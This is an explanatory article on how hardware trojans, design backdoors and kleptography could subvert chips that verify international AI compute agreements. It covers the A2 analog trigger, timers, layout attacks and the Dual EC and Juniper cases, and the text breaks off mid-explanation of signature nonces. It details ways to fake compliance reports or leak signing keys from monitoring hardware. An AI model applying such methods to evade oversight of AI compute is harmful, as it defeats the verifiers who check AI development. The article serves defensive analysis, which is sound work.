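# Hardware trojans and design backdoors in chips that verify AI agreements

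## How a verification chip is made and who could subvert it

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, hidden there by someone involved in designing or manufacturing the chip. The buyer installs the chip without knowing about the change. A related threat, the design backdoor, is hidden access or behaviour that the chip's own designer or vendor builds in. Tehranipoor's University of Florida lecture slides, *Hardware Trojan* (2021), list military, aerospace and financial equipment among the likely targets.

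Governments that fear the most powerful AI systems may agree to limits on training or using them, but few would hold back on a rival's word alone. They would want verification, too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. The party under inspection is the Prover and the party doing the checking is the Verifier. The paper assumes that any attempt to cheat comes from a well-resourced state.

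Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips, so much of the technical work on verification focuses on the data centres that house them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme it outlines combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in those data centres with a jointly verified facility for confidential analysis. The hardware is a verification chip, which observes AI computing and produces signed statements about it. Both sides have to believe those statements, whoever builds the chip.

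### What the chip would do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a scheme in which the Prover declares which models, data and code it ran on its large clusters, under technical protections that keep the contents confidential. The Verifier then has to establish that the declaration is accurate and complete. A verification chip helps by observing the workload, checking it against the declaration and signing a report of the result. It signs with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can use a matching public number to confirm that the report came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature does not show whether the device measured the workload correctly.

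Such checks can reveal the most when they run on the AI chip itself, which Baker and colleagues call on-chip verification. This approach builds on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then keep a signed record of everything the chip computes. Existing features of this kind have a poor security record even without deliberate sabotage. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware security. Off-chip verification avoids some of these problems by using separate devices, which engineers can design solely for security and attach to existing AI chips.

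The guarantee processor lies somewhere between the two. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as part of a design called FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the processor and an AI chip. The processor could read all the data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip, and some of the chip's internal state. It would use these readings to check an agreed claim, for instance that a training run stayed below a certain number of arithmetic operations. If the claim held, it would sign a certificate saying so, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. Processors in different enclosures could pool their readings over encrypted links, so one claim could cover thousands of chips. If anyone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the signing key. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled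 Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) would like the processor to be fast enough to re-check the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell AI chip. That is only about half a percent of a Blackwell's computing power, but a processor that fast would still be a substantial chip to inspect.

A network tap works from further away, reading the data that passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap placed where a data centre connects to the outside world. For each group of data packets, the tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. It sends only the hash to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data. Later the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the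 declared computation to check whether it produces the same outputs. The Verifier needs to check only a small sample, because 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing a Prover that has misreported one record in a thousand.

This tap captures results on their way out, so it would miss a secret computation that stays inside. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, on worst-case assumptions, a Prover could also smuggle about 40 megabits per second past the tap by hiding data in the small random variations of a model's answers. That is enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. Baker and colleagues consider taps deeper in the cluster, between servers or even between individual AI chips, which would capture more of the work. But the traffic there would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so each tap would have to either keep only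 a random sample or process the data on the spot.

### From code to working chip

Engineers design a modern chip by writing hardware description code, a program-like text that specifies what the chip does. They also buy ready-made circuit blocks, called IP cores, from other companies. *Hardware Trojans*, a survey of the field's first decade by Xiao, Forte and colleagues (2016), describes it as almost impossible for the developer of a complex chip to create every block in-house. A rogue engineer or any supplier of a block can therefore alter the design at this stage, and the design company itself can make any change it wants.

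Software then turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Anyone who supplies or tampers with that software could add gates that appear nowhere in the code.

The next product is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. According to HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, the owner of a design may give the code or the netlist to an outside design house, which generates the layout and so could change it. Much of the layout consists of standard cells, ready-made drawings of single gates that designers use repeatedly. In *LIB-TRAP*, Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examine an attack that uses a malicious cell library. The designer receives a library in which the trojan cells are inactive, and a dishonest foundry, the factory that makes the chip, later swaps in active versions.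 They converted two existing libraries in this way and could hide arbitrary trojans from the chip's designers.

The layout file then goes to the foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists several people who could change it during the hand-off: someone who intercepts it, an intruder in the foundry's file storage or submission portal, or a single foundry employee with access to intermediate files. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing each layer onto silicon, and controls almost everything from this point on. It can add, remove or modify gates, or change the chemical doping of a few transistors without altering the layout.

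An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would by default learn of a change to an existing chip's mask, because software enforces approvals and several layers of staff sign off. This protects well against a lone saboteur but much less well if management ordered the change, although each additional person who knows about it might tell someone.

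After manufacture, workers test the chips on the wafer, cut them apart, package each one and test it again. Someone at this stage can put a different piece of silicon into the package. Cankaya and colleagues include this substitution among the attacks that make it hard to obtain a chip that all parties trust. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey written from the attacker's perspective, also describes testing and distribution as stages where an attack can happen.

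The last stage is firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. With secure boot, the chip accepts only firmware that carries an approved signature, and the hardware vendor usually does the approving. The vendor can therefore change what a chip does after inspectors have finished with the silicon. The factory also burns a small piece of firmware permanently into the chip, and nobody can repair a flaw in that firmware or in the circuitry later.

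*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the countermeasures along this chain and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

### What a trojan in a verification chip could do

Many trojans have two parts. The trigger detects a condition, such as a certain value in the data, a count of clock cycles or a radio signal, and then switches on the payload, which does the damage. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active. Ordinary factory tests are a poor defence because, as Tehranipoor points out, they look for manufacturing defects and not for additional functions. Testers can work through the finite list of functions in a chip's specification, but they have no such list of the functions it shouldn't have.

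The obvious payload for a trojan in an AI agreement is a false report of compliance. A guarantee processor might undercount operations once a particular pattern appears in the training data, or a tap might send a hash of innocent data instead of a hash of the real traffic. A trojan could also leak the signing key to the Prover, which could then forge reports on any computer. The number of compromised chips a cheater needs depends on the aim. Aarne and Petrie (2025) estimate in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that evading rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised devices, while a few would allow some violations of rules on deployment. Stealing a powerful model out of the system might take only one.

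Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a sample of about one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contains 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 63 percent, but if it contains only one, the chance is 0.1 percent. The chance of detection is lower if examiners can miss the trojan in a device they inspect.

The second danger is that the Verifier could use the chip against the Prover. A verification chip needs access to model weights, code and data that companies and governments guard closely, and Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by putting an optical splitter on the fibre that carries hashes to the Verifier. The splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can confirm that it consists of correct hashes. A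 device that the Prover controls also re-times the signal, in case information is hidden in the spacing of the hash processor's messages.

The Prover also faces the risk that its chips could be disabled remotely. In one version of FlexHEG, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip unless it receives a firmware update about every three months, and some agreements would require a licence for the chip to operate. Aarne and Petrie note that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. They therefore doubt that each side could simply build the guarantee processors for the other's chips, although they think this arrangement is promising for the enclosures. A tap that all traffic must pass through raises a similar concern, since it could presumably block the traffic.

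So both parties have a motive to corrupt the same chip. A Prover who builds it could make it send false reports, and a Verifier who builds it could use it for spying or sabotage. This is a problem for any proposal in which one side supplies the hardware and asks the other to trust it.

### Which of the makers is dishonest

How much an inspector can find out depends on which parties are dishonest. Xiao and colleagues list the seven combinations in which at least one of the IP core supplier, the chip's developer and the foundry is untrusted. For a verification chip, the cases that matter most are those in which the designer, the foundry or both are working against the Verifier.

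If the foundry is dishonest but the designer is honest, the designer's clean layout can serve as a golden reference. An inspector can check the chip against it, for example by photographing the chip's layers under an electron microscope, though this is difficult at modern feature sizes.

Comparing chips with their design won't expose a backdoor that a dishonest designer put there, because an honest foundry will reproduce it faithfully in every chip and the two will match perfectly. The inspector has to study the design and decide whether each part has a legitimate purpose. Baker and colleagues add that the designer normally holds the authority to sign firmware, supplies the reference values others use to check that firmware, and publishes the chips' performance figures. The designer could understate those figures without any trojan. If a Prover's AI chips are faster than their specification,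 the Verifier will undercount their capacity, and the Prover can use the excess for undeclared work.

When the designer and foundry act together under one government, the Verifier can't rely on the design or count on the foundry to follow it. The designer and foundry can also divide the attack between them. The attack by Dharavath and colleagues is already split this way. The designer's files contain only inactive cells, so they may pass inspection, and the foundry supplies the rest. The designer is the victim in their version, but the attack would be even easier if the designer were complicit.

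Most research on hardware trojans nevertheless assumes a dishonest foundry and an honest designer, mainly because of how the industry works. A leading-edge factory costs so much that most companies design chips and pay someone else, often abroad, to make them. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, manufactures Nvidia's AI chips. The people who needed a solution were therefore designers worried about their suppliers. Xiao and colleagues observed in 2016 that academics had studied the dishonest-foundry model heavily for a decade. The model is also convenient for experiments, because researchers always have a clean design available.

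*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, published in 2026, still explicitly sets aside untrusted employees at the design house, subverted design software and malicious IP cores. It also limits the foundry-side attacker to replacing one standard cell with another from the same library, on the grounds that no defence is practical against an attacker without limits.

An AI treaty offers no such limits. Baker and colleagues describe a setting in which designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the Verifier because their government has told them to. A large share of the computer-security experts they interviewed remarked on how different this is from the threats they usually consider. The Verifier can't use most of the normal shortcuts, which rely on trusting some companies in the supply chain to check on the others. Petrie and Aarne add that a state under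 verification might help design and build the verification devices. It could assign hundreds of specialists to plant subtle weaknesses, such as an enclosure that one particular kind of laser attack can breach.

How fully this applies depends on who designed and made the chip. It would apply fully to an American Verifier examining a Huawei chip from a Chinese factory. A Chinese Verifier examining an Nvidia chip made by TSMC would be dealing with companies in two jurisdictions, but would have little reason to find that reassuring.

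In the treaty case, the attacker is stronger than in most of the literature, but the defender is stronger too. A company that buys chips has to accept what the seller will show it. States negotiating an agreement can demand the design files, station inspectors in the factory and take apart randomly chosen chips, and they can use their intelligence services to look for the conspiracy as well as the trojan. Almost nobody has tested whether these advantages outweigh the attacker's. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, the specific research problems this raises had mostly received little or no work.

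### Hardware the Prover runs and hardware the Verifier owns

Relying less on suspect hardware would shrink the problem. Baker and colleagues distinguish hardware that the Prover owns and runs from hardware that belongs to the Verifier. They reserve the heaviest precautions for devices that come from suppliers the Verifier does not trust and that the Prover operates. AI chips with on-chip verification would probably meet both conditions.

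Who operates the chip matters as much as who made it. A Prover who runs the chip chooses its input data, and can supply whatever value activates a trigger. It can also put instruments next to the chip, unless cameras and seals prevent this. If someone finds a flaw, the Prover cannot easily replace the chip, because the same chip also does the AI work. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 per chip.

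A Verifier with its own hardware has simpler options. It can buy from suppliers it trusts, run the same calculation on devices from several of them and compare the answers, and restrict access to the inputs. But a device that is separate from the AI chip is not necessarily under the Verifier's control. A guarantee processor is a separate chip with a single purpose, yet it sits in the Prover's building, wired to the Prover's AI chip. A network tap is in much the same position. The clearest case of Verifier hardware is a small separate cluster for analysing the evidence. The Verifier would supply and secure its machines, while the Prover would control what information leaves the room.

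Cankaya and colleagues go further and try to avoid using any processor that both sides must trust. Each side relies on its own components and monitors the other's through passive optical splitters. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes the same approach, using off-the-shelf parts and no deep inspection of silicon. Both designs instead need tight physical control of the site, since a single undetected cable or radio link would defeat them.

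Even then, to check a declared workload exactly, the Verifier may want to re-run it on the same kind of AI chip that the Prover used, and that chip may contain a backdoor. The Prover could instead convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware, but the results would match only approximately. The Verifier could also imitate the suspect chip in software, but according to one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, this takes around 10,000 times as much computing and is practical only on a very small scale.

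## The A2 trojan and the triggers that keep hidden circuits dormant

If a trojan made a guarantee processor undercount every training run, the first inspector to give the chip a workload of known size would see the wrong total and catch the trojan without opening the chip. For this reason, *Bomberman*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, calls trojans without a trigger trivial to detect in testing. An attacker who wants a false report needs a trigger that keeps the trojan dormant, and the chip's reports true, until the right moment. The less likely a tester is to set off the trigger by accident, the better it hides the trojan.

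### Rare values, sequences and timers

The simplest trigger compares a set of wires with a fixed pattern and switches on the payload when they match. If the pattern is 32 bits long, a random test has one chance in about 4.3 billion of matching it. A tester who runs 100 million random tests a second will match it after 43 seconds on average. With a 64-bit pattern, the average wait at the same speed is about 5,800 years. Each extra bit doubles the average wait and adds very little circuitry to the trojan.

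A government could test many copies of the chip at once. Ten thousand copies would cut the 5,800 years to seven months. But the attacker could lengthen the pattern to 80 bits, and the same ten thousand chips would then need about 38,000 years. Testers can also do better than random testing by targeting wires that rarely change.

A trigger can instead require several events in order. The same 16-bit value appearing four times in a row is as improbable as a single 64-bit value, but the trigger only has to recognise 16 bits and keep count. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) hides sequence triggers inside standard cells, assuming that the supplier of the cell library is dishonest. In the largest of its four designs, with about 160,000 gates, infecting 20 cells added 0.05 percent to the area. The paper reports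 that 100,000 random tests, tests directed at rare signals, machine-learning detectors and a formal comparison of the netlists all found nothing.

Some of those failures are less impressive than they sound. At 100 million tests a second, 100,000 tests take only a thousandth of a second. Comparing netlists could not have worked, because this attack leaves the netlist unchanged. But the experiment does show that an inspector who checks how the cells are connected, without checking the cells themselves, will miss a trojan inside one.

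A timer needs no input. On a chip that runs at a billion clock cycles a second, a 55-bit counter takes nearly 14 months to reach its limit and can then start the payload. Simulations of a design before manufacture typically cover millions of cycles, according to Trippel and colleagues, which is a few thousandths of a second of running time on such a chip. An attacker can disguise the counter by spreading it over several parts of the design, by encrypting the count so that successive values look random, or by advancing it only on irregular events.

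Until it fires, even a disguised timer never repeats a value and never runs through all its possible values. Trippel and colleagues built a detection tool based on this behaviour. The tool first flags every memory element in the design, and combinations of them, as possible timers. It then simulates the design and clears any that repeat a value or run through all their values, and engineers examine the rest. The tool found all six kinds of timer that the team planted in four designs, with a false-alarm rate below 1.2 percent. An inspector could use it on a verification chip if the designer provided the hardware description code or the netlist, but it cannot find a timer that a foundry adds later.

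### Physical conditions and trojans that are always on

A trigger can also respond to physical conditions instead of data. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (2018) mentions trojans that react to a sensor or to a glitch in the clock signal, and *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) cites one that exploits gradual wear in the silicon. Others respond to a dip in the supply voltage. A tester could try every digital input at room temperature and a steady voltage without ever setting off such a trigger.

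Someone who has the design can sometimes detect physical triggers. HaTCh is an algorithm that searches bought-in circuit blocks for trojans before manufacture. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* argues that unusual triggers don't defeat it, because the cause of the activation doesn't matter as long as some condition inside the circuit appears only when the trojan activates. HaTCh's guarantee doesn't cover anything the foundry adds or any trojan that leaks data through a side channel, a physical by-product of computing such as power use.

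Testing generally catches a trojan without a trigger because the trojan changes the chip's answers. The main exception is a trojan that leaks data through a side channel and leaves the answers correct. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) describe an early foundry attack that added about 100 gates to an encryption circuit. The extra gates leaked the secret key by varying the chip's power consumption, while the encryption stayed correct. To hide the signal, the attackers spread each bit of the key over many clock cycles, which made the key slower to recover. Yang and colleagues consider the need for physical access to the chip a drawback. A Prover has that access every day, so an always-on leak of the signing key would suit it well.

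Changes to the chemical doping of transistors can also work without a trigger. They are hard to see because they add no gates or wires, but they limit the attacker to altering existing circuits. This makes a sophisticated trigger difficult to build, so a doping change that corrupts the output may show up in testing. Another attack alters the manufacturing process so that every transistor ages too fast. The attacker cannot control when a particular chip fails, but this might be enough for someone who only wants the monitoring to break down.

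### How A2 works

Before A2, attackers had to choose between two kinds of detectable trojan, according to slides by Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan. A trojan without a trigger could be small, but it was always on, so testing would catch it. Adding logic to hide it from tests made it large enough for visual inspection or side-channel measurements to catch. The team wanted a small trojan that also had a good trigger, and presented A2 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2016.

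*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* describes an attacker at the foundry who receives a finished layout, cannot enlarge the chip or move its components, and does not know which tests the customer will run. Standard cells typically cover only 60 to 70 percent of the chip's area because the wiring needs room, so the attacker can still add circuitry in the gaps between them.

An ordinary trigger of this type would count events with digital logic, but A2 stores charge in a capacitor. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge moves onto the capacitor, which leaks constantly. Occasional switching leaves the capacitor nearly empty, but if the wire switches rapidly for long enough, charge arrives faster than it leaks away, the voltage crosses a threshold and the payload acts. Once the switching stops, the capacitor drains and the trojan becomes dormant again.

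The team built A2 into the OR1200, an open-source processor, and had chips made in a 65-nanometre process. For the trigger, they chose a wire that signals a division by zero. Normal programs have no reason to divide by zero repeatedly, but an attacker's program can do it in a loop. The payload changed a single bit, which determines whether a program has ordinary or full privileges, so any user who knew the trigger could take control of the processor. A second version required activity on two wires that rarely switch together. Many wires were suitable, since about 3 percent of the processor's wires hardly switched when the team simulated one program.

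The trigger can be as small as one added gate. Yang and colleagues report that A2 takes up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. The trigger itself appears to take up only about 0.0006 percent, based on the dimensions on their photograph (6.4 by 2 micrometres on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres). A digital version they built for comparison needed 91 cells.

Both versions of the attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. In separate measurements, the trigger fired after an average of 7 to 14 switches of the wire, depending on the version and the switching speed. The team also ran five standard benchmark programs at the same six temperatures, and none set off either version. Five programs are a small sample of what a processor might run, but they came from five different classes of application. Even if a tester set off the trojan by accident, they would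 have to be checking the privilege bit to notice, because most software runs the same at any privilege level.

Temperature affected the results because charge leaks faster from a warm capacitor. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to build a trigger that works only in the cold. An inspector who tested the chip in a heated laboratory would learn little about how it behaves in a chilled server hall.

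### Whether anyone would find it

Yang and colleagues argue that existing detection methods based on power, delay or temperature would miss A2 because its effects are too small to distinguish from noise, but they did not run those methods on their chips. They measured the processor's power consumption at 6 to 24 milliwatts, with readings varying by about 3 microwatts. They could not measure the trigger's power separately, but in simulation it used at most half a microwatt. The trigger slowed the wire it was attached to by 1.2 trillionths of a second, less than 1/3,000 of the chip's clock cycle.

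The usual digital simulation tools model ones and zeros and leave out the charge on a capacitor. Circuit simulators do model charge, but they take impractically long to simulate a whole processor for thousands of clock cycles, so the A2 team had to manufacture a chip to find out whether the attack worked. In any case, a trojan that the foundry adds isn't in the files the designer simulates.

Yang and colleagues' argument that A2 is hard to detect is weakest on physical inspection. They say that even someone who removed the chip's layers one by one and photographed them under an electron microscope would be unlikely to find the malicious gate, because it looks almost identical to all the others. That similarity would hide it from someone looking for a strange gate, but it matters much less to an inspector who has the correct layout and is looking for a gate where the layout has none. The team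 also concede that A2 is easier to see in the metal layers than a doping change. They accepted this because every customer tests chips, while taking them apart is prohibitively expensive.

A commercial buyer might well find destructive inspection too expensive, but governments checking a treaty could afford to destroy some chips, and they wouldn't have to examine the whole of each one. Yang and colleagues suggest that inspectors might concentrate on the area around the memory elements that matter most for security. On a verification chip, these would include the ones that hold the signing key and the running count of operations. A payload like A2's has to connect to the element it changes, so part of the trojan should be nearby even if the trigger is some distance away. No one has demonstrated this targeted search on an A2 chip, and it needs a layout from an honest designer for comparison.

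Yang and colleagues preferred a defence in which trusted circuits watch the untrusted ones while the chip is running. Hou, He and colleagues built a monitor of this kind in *R2D2* (2018). It counts how often a guarded wire switches within a set period and raises an alarm if the number is abnormally high. They added the monitor and an A2-like trojan to a processor and had it made in a 130-nanometre process. In simulation, the trojan needed 180 switches to fire, but the alarm went off at 64 and prevented the attack. The monitor needed only about 80 gates.

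However, Hou and colleagues knew which wire their trojan used and guarded that one. A real defender would have to guess among a processor's many rarely used wires. The alarm is also just an interrupt request to the processor, so it has no effect if the firmware ignores it. Anyone building a verification chip would first need to decide who makes the monitor, because a suspect foundry that makes both the monitor and the rest of the chip can tamper with both.

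### Filling the empty space

A2 and most other foundry trojans need free space in the layout, but it is hard for a designer to leave none. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *TroLLoc* that A2 may fit into 20 placement sites, the small slots into which a layout is divided, and that even a very dense layout will have that many free. An attacker can also make space, for example by removing filler cells, which have no logical function. Wang and colleagues therefore combine dense layouts with logic locking, which adds gates that work properly only after someone loads a secret key into the finished chip. Without the key, the foundry cannot fully work out what the circuit does, so it has more trouble choosing what to attack. This would help a treaty only if the party holding the key were honest.

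The largest trial of such defences was a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, which Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues published in December 2024. The contest used a 7-nanometre process, far closer to current AI chips than A2's 65-nanometre process. Fourteen teams registered to defend the layouts, and four got through the qualifying round. Those four teams had 23 designers, who spent an estimated 3,240 hours on their defences. A red team of three experts spent about 1,080 hours attacking the layouts.

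The defenders received layouts of six encryption circuits and had to follow the manufacturing rules while making them harder to alter. They shrank the chips, added useful components, lengthened some wiring to use up free tracks, and moved cells to break up the gaps. Neither side was allowed to use filler cells. The red team prepared 36 trojans that would leak data, cause errors or waste power, and inserted them with the software that chip companies use to make late corrections to a layout.

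No defending team removed all the open placement sites or all the free wiring tracks from any of the six circuits. One team eliminated every gap of 20 or more adjacent open sites from one of the most difficult layouts, but the red team still inserted a data-leaking trojan there without breaking any manufacturing rules. The red team's most aggressive method undid some of the defenders' additions, replaced oversized gates with smaller ones and moved existing cells aside. It got every trojan into every layout, but most of the altered layouts broke manufacturing rules, and a foundry probably could not have made them without changes.

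The contest rules had barred the red team from improving its methods while the defenders improved theirs. After the contest, the red team improved its methods and attacked the top three teams' layouts again. Its software could now insert 18 of 108 trojans with no violations, up from one. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that, with some repairs by hand, about 84 percent could be inserted with no violations. Each automatic insertion took tens of minutes, so a dishonest employee could insert a trojan without delaying production.

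The contest is limited evidence about real factories. It used an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process, and nobody manufactured the chips. The organisers told the attackers which memory elements held sensitive data, which a real foundry would have to work out. The trojans also didn't have to evade tests on a finished chip, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that such tests might expose them. But the defenders had advantages too, including being able to see altered versions of their own layouts. The results suggest that hardening makes an attacker's work slower and more awkward, but that a Verifier shouldn't count on it to keep a trojan out.

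### Who could send the trigger

A data centre operator can disconnect a verification chip from every outside network. How much this helps against a trojan depends on who planted it.

Isolating the chip does not hinder a trojan that serves the Prover, because the Prover supplies the data that the chip observes and can also change the temperature. A2 would be less convenient for the Prover, because Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run programs on the infected processor, and a guarantee processor might accept only firmware that both sides have approved. The Prover would then need a wire whose activity it could control through the observed data alone. Yang and colleagues expect such an indirect trigger to work, for example in a radar chip that responds to a certain type of aircraft, but they did not test it.

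A trojan that serves the Verifier has to work inside the Prover's defences. Trippel and colleagues note that data-based triggers cannot target machines with no outside connection, because someone has to supply the data after installation. A timer avoids this problem because the attacker needs neither access to the chip nor advance knowledge of how its owner will use it. A timer would be enough for sabotage, such as shutting down a rival's AI chips on a chosen date, but spying would also require a way to get the stolen data out.

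Regular resets would be an easy precaution against simple timers. If the agreement required the chip to lose power once a day, a counter in ordinary memory would restart from zero each time. Testers could then run sample chips for longer than a day, so that any timer short enough to fire in service would also fire in the test. They would have to check the chips' results throughout and, in case the timer counted events, keep the chips as busy as they would be in service. Resets would not stop a trigger that keeps its count in permanent memory or depends on wear.

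Complete isolation is also unlikely, because the chip needs outside inputs to do its job. A firmware update, a renewed licence or a random number that the Verifier sends as a challenge could each contain a trigger. The random number would be the hardest to screen, since a 64-bit trigger looks like any other random number. The two sides could reduce this risk by generating the number jointly, so that neither could choose it.

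Outsiders may also be able to deliver the trigger. If the data centre serves the public, a guarantee processor that reads everything entering the AI chip will also read what customers type, in encoded form. If the centre trains models on text from the internet, an attacker could publish the trigger on a web page and wait for someone to collect it. Both methods would be unreliable, because the attacker could not be sure how the software would transform the text before it reached the chip.

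A barrier in the chip's logic doesn't block every physical signal either. *Design for Assurance* (2023) describes an attack on a shared FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, in which over-clocking remotely activates a trojan in a logically isolated section. A guarantee processor would share its enclosure, and perhaps its power supply, with an AI chip running the Prover's code. A workload that switched between heavy and light computation could make the voltage or temperature rise and fall in a pattern that a trojan might detect. Separate power and cooling would make that harder but would take up some space inside the enclosure.

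## Dual EC and cryptography that leaks its own keys

A trojan that falsifies reports must give a wrong answer at some point, and a tester who happened to trigger it could notice. A chip can instead leak its signing key through numbers in its reports that look random to everyone except the attacker, and every report it sends can still be correct.

Young and Yung introduced this kind of attack in 1996 and developed it in *Kleptography* (1997). The attacker builds a public key into the device and keeps the matching private key. The device encrypts its own secrets with the public key and hides the result in values that are supposed to be random. Well-encrypted data looks random, so nobody without the private key can tell these values from genuinely random ones. Even a rival who takes the device apart and finds the public key can't use it to read the leaked secrets.

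More testing doesn't help here, although with enough chips and time it may eventually find a rare trigger. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) points out that a subverted device can leak its secrets while its output remains indistinguishable from an honest device's, so an inspector has to find out how the device calculates the output.

### How Dual EC works

The best-documented case is Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator designed at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. NIST, the US standards institute, published it as a standard in 2006. Generators of this type expand a small amount of physical randomness into a long series of numbers. They keep a secret number, the internal state, and update it as they produce output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output.

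Dual EC works on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives a point written sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s has more than 70 digits, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP.

The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If the internal state is s, the generator calculates sQ and outputs most of its first coordinate. The first coordinate of sP becomes the next state. An observer can nearly reconstruct sQ from the output, but this normally doesn't help them find sP.

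Someone who knows how P and Q are related can use sQ to find the generator's next state. On this curve P is always a multiple of Q, so P = dQ for some number d. Multiplying sQ by d gives s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next state. If d were 7, the attacker would add seven copies of sQ. The generator withholds 16 bits of the coordinate, so the attacker must try up to 65,536 possibilities and check which one fits the next output. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tried this with a Q of their own, and 32 bytes of output identified the state every time.

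Whoever creates Q can know d by choosing d as a secret number and multiplying P by it to get Q. Everyone else sees two ordinary-looking points and cannot find d or tell whether anyone knows it.

### The warnings and the withdrawal

NIST had reason to worry before it published the standard. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the emails, in which Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who knew that private key, d, could use the backdoor. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had rejected it and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The alternative would have made it much harder for anyone to know d.

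Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, made the problem widely known at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a backdoor, since they didn't know how Q had been chosen. NIST responded to public criticism by saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept the standard. An appendix allowed users to generate their own points, but only products that used the official points could get government certification, so manufacturers who wanted to sell to the US government had a reason to keep the suspicious constant.

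In September 2013, the *New York Times* and other newspapers reported on secret NSA documents that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in one of its products. NIST left Dual EC out of the revised standard in 2015.

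This is strong evidence, but nobody has published d, so outsiders can't prove that the NSA has it. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow. That is hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make it the default. George also doubted that the attack would work in practice. Researchers including Bernstein and colleagues had already put their own points into four encryption libraries and attacked the connections these protected. Most versions of the attack took between one second and about three hours on a cluster of 16 processors.

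### Juniper's replaced constant

Dual EC also shows what can happen when someone takes over another party's backdoor. In October 2008 the network equipment company Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software in its NetScreen routers, which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper generated its own Q and has never explained how. It said the design was safe anyway, because a second generator processed Dual EC's output before anyone saw it.

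In *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found that the second generator never ran. The two generators shared a loop counter, and the first always left it at its final value, so the loop meant to run the second exited immediately. The 2008 release also lengthened a random value that the routers send unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, when an attacker needs about 26. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes, and Juniper has declined to say why.

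In 2012 an unknown party got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also had to update the answer that the software's self-test expected, but nothing else. From then on, whoever knew the number behind the new Q could decrypt traffic that had been readable only to someone who knew the number behind Juniper's Q. The change stayed in the product, which the US government used, until an internal code review in late 2015. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the attack by buying a router, installing a Q of their own and decrypting its connections.

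No test of the output could have exposed the new constant. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that its second generator never ran. But an inspector who compared the 2012 software with an earlier copy would have seen the new Q at once. The 2008 version was harder to challenge because there was no clean copy to compare it with, so someone had to ask why a router needed Dual EC and where Juniper had got its constant. An inspector would have to ask the same questions about any constant that a designer built into a verification chip.

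### How a signature gives away the key

A verification chip signs every report, and most common signature schemes require a fresh secret number each time, called a nonce. In simplified form, the Schnorr signature scheme uses the equation

z = k + h × x

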